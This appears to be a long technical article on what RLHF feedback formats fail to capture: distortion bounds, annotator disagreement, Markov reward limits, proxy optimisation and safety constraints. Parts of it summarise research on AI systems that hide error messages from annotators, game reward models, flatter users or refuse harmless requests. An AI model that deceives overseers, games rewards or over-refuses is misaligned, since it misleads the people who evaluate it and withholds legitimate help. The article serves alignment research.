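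The third reason is that some plausible formulas hide strength even when the learner knows them. Suppose that people choose the first response with probability

$$\frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities themselves, without the exponential function. Utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 then give the same 67% as utilities of 0.008 and 0.004, so the answers don't show which queries matter most. Zhao and colleagues prove that distortion can grow in direct proportion to the number of strategies in this case. The loss is larger than in their first theorem because they now let some queries matter more than others, not because noise makes comparisons less informative.

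The results on the two sides are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the pattern of people's mistakes. Which pattern people follow is an empirical question, and it may differ between comparing paintings and comparing medical advice.

Large differences would be hard to measure even if people followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. With $\beta = 1$, people choose the worse option about once in 1,100 answers if the gap is 7, and once in 1.2 million if it is 14. Telling a serious harm from one twice as serious could therefore take thousands of answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of questions also grows because the formula is almost flat for large gaps. Zhu and colleagues' proof doesn't need repeated questions because it assumes that the same weights apply to every prompt, so related pairs also provide information. But its result then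 depends on whether the assumed features capture what makes one error worse than another.

Adding annotators doesn't fix a wrong noise formula either. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure how far each annotator's choice probabilities differ from the ideal ones and add up the differences over $K$ rounds of training. If the total for each of $M$ annotators can be as large as $\omega$, the reward lost during training is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

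$$\max\big\{\sqrt{K/M},\; \omega\big\}$$

If the probabilities are off by two percentage points in each of 10,000 rounds, $\omega$ is 200. Going from one annotator to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10, but the second term stays at 200. The loss can be even worse if the learner treats the answers as unbiased.

### A few cardinal answers

Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of cardinal feedback, such as a flag on especially poor responses. They rely on a result about elections from Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*. Here the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. If each voter ranks $m$ candidates and then answers on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions about their value, the distortion stays below a fixed limit, however many candidates there are. For 1,024 candidates, the method works roughly as follows:

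1. Ask a voter how much their favourite candidate is worth to them.
2. Find the last candidate in their ranking who is worth at least half as much. Checking the middle of the remaining list each time takes about ten questions.
3. Do the same for a quarter, an eighth and so on, for about ten levels.
4. Treat all candidates between two of these cut-off points as worth the same as the lowest of them.
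5. Add up these values over all voters and elect the candidate with the highest total.

This takes about 100 questions per voter instead of 1,024. Each assumed value is within about a factor of two of the true one, so the winner can't be much worse than the best option. In the three-strategy example, asking how good C is on each query would reveal the three scores of 0.9.

Amanatidis and colleagues show that the limit on distortion still holds, with a worse constant, if every stated value is wrong by up to a fixed factor. Yes-or-no questions such as "Is this at least twice as good as that?" also work if each voter's values add up to the same total. With only about $\log m$ value questions per voter, distortion can still grow with the square root of $m$. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that a better method could keep distortion below a fixed limit with about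 $\log m$ questions per voter.

The remedy requires 100 questions for each voter, which here means each query. A developer with 33,000 prompts, as InstructGPT had, would need about 3.3 million cardinal answers, as well as a ranking of all the strategies on every prompt. If the model uses one strategy for a whole category of queries, scoring the strategies on a random sample from that category might be enough, but a sample can miss rare queries where a great deal is at stake. The values must also use the same unit for every query, which is the main difficulty with scores and prices.

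### When annotators disagree

The loss in the three-strategy example can occur even when everyone agrees. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the case where people disagree. It assumes that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and answers one question according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer aims for the highest average utility but can't tell who has which preferences.

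Suppose $\beta = 5$. One fifth of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When A is compared with another response, almost everyone in the minority chooses A, as do 38% of the majority, whose preference against it is weak. A therefore wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also split 50–50 against each other, because nobody prefers one to another. The comparison data would look the same if a different response had A's utilities, so no algorithm can identify A from them. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20, while the others have only 0.08.

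Strong preferences lose influence here because choice probabilities level off. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its votes lean only four times as far from 50–50. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with enough responses to choose from, every method that relies on one comparison per person has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

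This is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.5 for $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 for $\beta = 10$. As people choose more consistently, their answers give less information about how strongly they prefer one option, and the possible loss grows.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, without giving each response a reward. Ordinary RLHF can do about twice as badly when $\beta$ is large, even if training can move the model any distance from its starting point. Developers normally restrict that movement, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular response that the restricted model can hardly ever give. The reward model fits those comparisons well but wrongly scores the two responses that the restricted model can choose between.

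If each person answers several questions, a more elaborate method might find the minority from the pattern of their answers, much as full rankings reveal groups. RLHF and Nash learning don't do this, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower limit still applies to both methods.

Knowing something about each user can also help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use one comparison per person to train a single system that can respond differently to different groups of users. They prove that the limit from Gölz and colleagues holds within every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give, the distortion for that group approaches 1, meaning no loss. In a test with comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the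 distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than open-ended conversation. If the groups have nothing to do with people's tastes, grouping does not improve the worst case.

### What a reward function cannot represent

A reward function can fail to capture an aim even if the annotator explains it perfectly. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such reward can express certain tasks, such as requiring a robot to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction it picks.

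A smaller case shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. A person accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. If $L_1$ is the reward for turning left in the first room, and the other rewards follow the same pattern, then

$$(L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2) = (L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2)$$

The left side is the sum of the totals for the two acceptable routes, and the right side is the same sum for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable routes earn the highest possible total, both unacceptable routes must earn it too.

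Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and a reward was suitable if it made exactly those policies the best. In nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. Real aims aren't random, so the share of failures is weak evidence of how often designers run into this problem. For small environments, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

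The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. If the state records the first turn, the reward for the second turn can depend on it. This is easy when the designer knows what to record, but recording everything is rarely practical. For example, a robot that chooses among four directions has about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps.

Language models avoid part of the problem because the reward covers a complete response, so it can favour responses that use either British or American spelling throughout. But it can't capture a preference that spans conversations, such as giving every user the same answer to a question when either of two answers would be fine.

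Hard constraints are another kind of aim that a single reward can't express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that one reward can combine several objectives only by giving each a fixed weight. Suppose a delivery robot must have at least a 99% chance of finishing the day without a collision. Below that limit only safety matters, and above it only deliveries matter. Consider four policies:

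| Policy | Chance of no collision | Parcels per day |
|---|---|---|
| P | 97% | 100 |
| Q | 98% | 1 |
| S | 99% | 10 |
| T | 99.9% | 9 |

Q should rank above P because both miss the limit and Q is safer. With fixed weights, this means one percentage point of safety must be worth more than 99 parcels. S should rank above T because both meet the limit and S delivers more, so 0.9 percentage points of safety must be worth less than one parcel. No fixed weights can produce both rankings.

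This result requires the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy the best. They reject this weaker standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. A large penalty for collisions can approximate the limit, but the right penalty depends on what the robot can do in a particular environment. The alternative is to keep safety and deliveries as separate rewards and use an algorithm that enforces the limit.

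Risk aversion is similar. Skalse and Abate describe a person who prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Taking the square root of the total reward can represent this preference, since it makes the certain reward worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average. But a second reward of 1 then adds only 0.41 when the first added 1, so its value depends on what the robot has already earned. A Markov reward can't represent this unless the state includes a running total. A reward for a complete response can include the square root directly, though it can't express caution about the total effect of many responses.

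Some instructions, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concern what a robot could have done, such as "Always be able to return to the start." If a door locks behind a robot that never tries to go back, its path is the same as if the door had stayed open. A designer who knows the building could penalise every place with no way back, but those places change whenever somebody changes a lock. A person can give the instruction in one sentence, but no single ordinary reward function can represent it for every building.

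### Formats and the preferences they can express

The table shows what unlimited answers in each format can express. "If" introduces an assumption the format needs, and "No" means that more answers of the same kind wouldn't help. The entries in the last two columns also depend on the reward function.

| Format | Which result is better | Whether any is good enough | How much better | Aims that depend on history | A fixed limit on risk |
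|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | No, beyond success or failure | Yes | No | If the state records the history | No |
| Demonstration | If the demonstrator could have chosen either | No | If mistakes follow a known formula | If the reward covers whole trajectories | No |
| Comparison or ranking | Yes | If doing nothing is one of the options | If mistakes follow a known formula | If the reward covers whole trajectories | No |
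| Comparison of gambles | Yes | If doing nothing is one of the options | If people weigh probabilities accurately | If the reward covers whole trajectories | If training enforces the limit separately |
| Score | If the scale is fine enough | If annotators use the scale alike | If each step on the scale is worth the same | If the reward covers whole trajectories | No |
| Price for the better option | Yes | No | If the price is small compared with the person's wealth | If the reward covers whole trajectories | No |
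| Thumbs up or down | If one is good and the other bad | If the people who click are typical | If click rates follow a known formula | If the reward covers whole trajectories | No |
| Correction | If the corrected version is better | If silence means approval | If larger corrections mean worse faults | If the reward covers whole trajectories | No |
| Free language | Yes | Yes | If people can put a figure on it | If the reward covers whole trajectories | If training enforces the limit separately |

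## When a lost preference becomes a safety problem

Losing a preference is often harmless. If comparisons don't show how strongly a user prefers short paragraphs, at worst the model writes paragraphs that are too long. The loss becomes dangerous when training optimizes strongly for the preferences the feedback captured and damages something the feedback left out.

### Optimising around an omission

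Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this damage is unavoidable. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. A robot optimises a proxy for the person's utility that covers only some of these attributes.

Suppose an assistant divides 10 units of effort between adding detail to its answers ($a$) and checking them for dangerous errors ($b$). The user's true utility is $\ln a + \ln b$, so each additional unit of either adds less than the one before. Annotators notice the detail but not the checking, so the proxy is $\ln a$.

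| Detail, checking | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9, 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 2.29 | about 0 |
| 9.99, 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The last step raises the proxy by 0.009 and lowers true utility by 2.29. Further steps lower it without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and an attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Changing the example shows why these conditions matter. If utility were $a + b$, every split would give a utility of 10, so neglecting checking wouldn't lower it. If the assistant always had to spend at least one unit on checking, utility would never fall below 2.20. And if effort were unlimited, the assistant could add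 detail without checking less.

The damage also depends on the proxy omitting checking completely. If the proxy only undervalued checking, as in $9\ln a + \ln b$, the best split would be 9 and 1, and the assistant would stop there however long it trained. A format that conveys a preference too weakly therefore does limited damage in this example, though utility may still end up low. With a weight of 99 instead of 9, it ends up at about 0. The damage has no limit when the format leaves the preference out, as goal photographs leave out the route.

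Optimising an incomplete proxy can help for a while. Starting from a split of 1 and 9, adding detail raises true utility from 2.20 to 3.22 at an even split, after which true utility starts to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a model of a content platform that optimises any two of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being.

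They also analyse two ways to prevent the fall. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. In the example, the designer would reward detail until it overtook checking and then switch. Updating guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining constant attributes with regular updates leads to the best possible state.

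Updating also requires someone to notice the damage. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but flattery is easy to see. If an assistant stopped checking its answers, months could pass before anyone noticed.

### Two questions in one pool of answers

A preference can also disappear after annotators have expressed it clearly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, information that affects people's answers but never reaches the reward model. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students with low incomes. If the reward model has no information about who gave each answer, it learns to favor responses that leave the grants out, even though a minority of users badly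 need to hear about them.

The hidden context can also be which question the annotator was asked. Developers often ask some annotators which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful, then train one reward model on all the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this model ranks responses by their Borda count, as in the three-strategy example.

Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas, and half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness:

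| Response | Helpfulness points | Harmlessness points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with a safety warning | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Instructions without a warning | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vague general remarks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The instructions with a warning come first, although the annotators who judged harm preferred both the refusal and the vague remarks. This dangerous response wins because the comparison included the second response, which is even worse. Without the second response, the other three would tie at 2 points each.

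To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each model scored one safe and one harmful response to each prompt.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
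|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The researchers didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the percentages show what the reward models favoured, not how often a chatbot would have complied. The model in the second row has a low rate, but it judges helpfulness no better than chance.

Their remedy gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. The range is wide if annotators disagreed about responses of that kind. The developer then judges each response by the score it would exceed 99% of the time. For example, a harmful answer with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 gets about −5.0, while a refusal with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −0.2. With the better of two versions, the reward model favoured the harmful response in 13.4% of cases,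 and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

The developers could have kept the two-button format and still separated the two objectives by recording which question each annotator answered. The range of scores is more useful when nobody knows what the hidden context is, for instance because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

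Sometimes the annotator doesn't know enough to give the right answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a failed installation is worth −4, a failure with hidden errors −6, and no attempt 0. If the log shows an error, the annotator values the attempt at −4. If the log is clean, the annotator thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and values the attempt at 0.3 × (−6) = −1.8. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding errors, even though hiding them makes the true result worse. Training stops rewarding this only if the annotator puts the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

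A more suspicious annotator can cause a different problem. Some installations succeed silently, and the annotator takes the silence as a sign that the assistant skipped the work. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if partial observation leads RLHF to a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the annotator.

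Lang and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes correct for what the annotator couldn't see, but that unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the annotator's beliefs may still not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the annotator considers both cases equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values from the comparisons. The answers fit a value of 6 for an honest success and 4 for one with suppressed errors, but they also fit 0 for the honest success and 10 for the other, which would make suppression the best choice.

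In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that accounted for the annotator's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the annotator's answers weren't enough to identify the best policy.

A finer scale wouldn't help. A score of −1.8 measures the annotator's belief more precisely than a comparison does, but the belief is just as wrong. Rankings and prices have the same problem. Free language could help, because the annotator knows what they want but not what happened. They can write "Never hide an error message" without knowing whether the assistant has hidden one, but someone who can see the commands must then apply the rule. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting annotators question the system, or combining many cheap judgments of partial records with a few expensive judgments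 of complete ones.

### Why comparisons often work anyway

Chatbots trained on comparisons are usually helpful and usually refuse dangerous requests. One reason is that the preferences people express often correlate with the ones they leave out. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot at OpenAI on comparisons about helpfulness only, with no unsafe requests. Reinforcement learning still made it somewhat safer, perhaps because annotators favoured polite responses.

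Although polite, this chatbot gave unsafe answers to between 14% and 31% of 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, depending on which of three automated graders judged the answers. The researchers then added human safety data. Annotators rated responses to safety-related requests from 1 to 7 and supplied ideal answers, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. The share of unsafe answers fell to between 0.2% and 1.2%, although the new comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data.

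Comparisons could therefore convey a safety preference very well once annotators saw the right requests and had clear instructions. For a request that the chatbot should always refuse, annotators only need to rank the refusal above the dangerous answer, without saying how much worse the dangerous answer is.

The first chatbot trained on the human safety data refused every harmless request in the test. The data contained too few comparisons in which annotators had ranked a needless refusal low, so the reward model had learned to score refusals highly for any request. The researchers had to correct the choice of comparisons in the dataset, but they didn't need a richer feedback format.

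### Limits on drift from the original model

Developers can also contain errors in the reward model by limiting how far training changes the system. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. In the effort example, a limit on drift might stop the assistant at 9 and 1, before the worst losses.

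Whether the KL penalty is enough depends on how rare the reward model's largest errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values more often. If the original model gives a flawed response with probability $q$ and training raises this to $p$, the KL divergence is roughly $p \ln(p/q)$.

Suppose a flawed response mistakenly earns a reward of $t$, and the trained model gives it just often enough to raise the average reward by 10. The last two columns show the resulting KL divergence:

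| Mistaken reward $t$ | Share of responses | Heavy tail, $q = 1/t^2$ | Light tail, $q = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10 |

If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the system can gain the same undeserved reward with almost no penalty by making its mistakes rarer and more extreme, whereas the penalty stays high if the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty keeps improving the results if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the response's true value, and that value has no upper limit.

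They tested two openly available reward models, and the rewards looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Even a search for text that would fool one of the models found little to exploit. Using the best such text in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubt that it holds in practice. It fails completely in the effort example, because any extra effort spent on detail is taken from checking. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

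*Correlated Proxies* (2024) guarantees a lower limit on how much the true reward changes when a policy stays close to the original, provided the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together under the original policy. In a traffic simulation, a policy that exploited the proxy made cars wait indefinitely on motorway slip roads. Human drivers rarely do that, so a limit on unusual behaviour would discourage it.

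*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) questions the standard penalty, calling it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not fix the proxy. The paper cites large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the penalty. At least one of these used rule-based rewards, so the result may not apply to rewards learned from people.

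*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which the current model periodically replaced the original one in the penalty. In theory, making this replacement $k$ times has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $k$. The two approaches did earn similar scores from the reward model, but the replacements led to a significantly higher true reward, so the path training takes matters as well as how far the model moves from the original.

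### What a pretrained model already knows

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it receives any feedback. If the comparisons don't determine a preference, the model may still infer it correctly from what it learned from that text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested how useful this knowledge is by training a reward model without human labels.

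The method searches for a set of labels that predict one another well. For each pair of responses, the pretrained model estimates how likely a label is, given the labels on all the other pairs. The search also rejects contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. On a public dataset, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority of four people in 68.0% of cases, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on individual people's labels.

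Wen and colleagues then used 5,000 pairs they had labelled this way to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on conversation and safety and lower on mathematics and programming. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the test wouldn't reveal the loss of a preference that this model also lacked.

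People still had to specify what the labels should measure, by asking which response was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". When Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, the method predicted that person's choices no better than chance. A pretrained model can probably infer that a wrong drug dose is worse than a clumsy sentence, but it can't infer one hospital's unusual rule about that drug unless somebody mentions it.

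The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that ordinary training on text leaves a usable reward function inside the model. The proof assumes that the text shows nearly optimal behaviour, but much of the text on the internet does not.

Feedback can also override what a model learned in pretraining. Siththaranjan and colleagues started from pretrained language models too, and the one they trained on helpfulness comparisons still scored the harmful response higher in more than half of the jailbreaks. Their models were much weaker than Claude 4 Sonnet, so a stronger one might retain more of that knowledge.

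### A separate channel for harm

Developers can keep comparisons and add a narrow question about harm. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $r$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $c$, which gives more harmful responses higher numbers. The labels fix the level of these numbers by pushing the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it. Training then solves

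$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \le 0$$

In practice, the system maximises $r - \lambda c$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it learns. While the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. Once the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training can focus on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. When annotators gave one overall preference instead, training improved helpfulness much more than safety. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.65% of these overall preferences, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the questions were separate. None of seven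 fixed weights on harm worked as well as the adjustable one.

The separate rankings restore the context lost in pooling, and the labels show whether any response is acceptable. The constraint also gives developers a fixed limit on harm.

But the limit applies to the average. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average of −0.1, so they meet the limit even though one is very harmful. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but settled for the average because the stricter version was hard to train.

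Later methods strengthen Safe RLHF's constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint, and proposes a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That could catch the tenth response in the example. But the cost still comes from comparisons and yes-or-no labels, so it may not show how much worse a fatal error is than an insult.

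### Flags for severe cases

A flag for potentially fatal or irreversible harm would add some of the missing information about severity. Annotators could compare responses as before and press a third button when one might cause such harm. Dai and colleagues' safety label is similar, but it puts every kind of harm in the same category.

A severity flag can be useful even though it conveys little information on average. If annotators flag one response in a thousand, each decision to flag or not carries only about 0.011 bits on average, compared with up to 1 bit for a comparison. These figures measure information about the reward function, but not how much depends on that information. A developer who sets a limit on flagged responses doesn't have to decide how many improvements in style are worth one fatal error.

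Flags are also hard to learn from because they are rare. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 ordinary responses would yield only ten examples, so developers need to look for severe cases deliberately. From the second round of training, Dai and colleagues had researchers write prompts to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data.

A flag restores only the distinction between severe harm and everything else. It doesn't separate a harm to one person from a harm to thousands. To separate those, a developer would need several levels of flag or a few direct questions about value, like those that keep distortion low in elections.

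### Written rules

A written rule can state the reason for a preference. When Mu and colleagues asked people to rank responses about self-harm, some favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. These rankings don't show whether a reward model should reward sympathy, a referral to a hotline or that particular number, whereas a rule can specify which.

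Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a response. The total reward is then

$$R = r + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $r$ comes from the helpfulness reward model. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that responses that follow the policy better get a higher total. People had to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the instructions for the language model.

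Human evaluators then compared chatbots trained in three ways, on a mixture of harmless and unsafe requests:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on rules had the best combined score, but that score treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally bad. Between 4% and 5% of its answers to the 790 unsafe requests were unsafe, several times the share for the chatbot trained on human safety data. The chatbot trained on human safety data refused many more harmless requests, but it is the better choice if one percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as one point of needless refusals.

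Rules can cover cases that no annotator has seen, and a developer can change a rule without collecting new comparisons. But somebody has to think of each rule and decide when it applies. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 100 rules and a model trained to select the most important ones for each prompt. The selection is needed because many of the rules are irrelevant to a given prompt, as a rule about mental health is to a question about data privacy.

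The grader must also be capable enough to apply the rules. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Even a perfect grader can check only what it is given. It can confirm that a refusal contains an apology, but to enforce a rule against hiding error messages, it needs the commands as well as the log.
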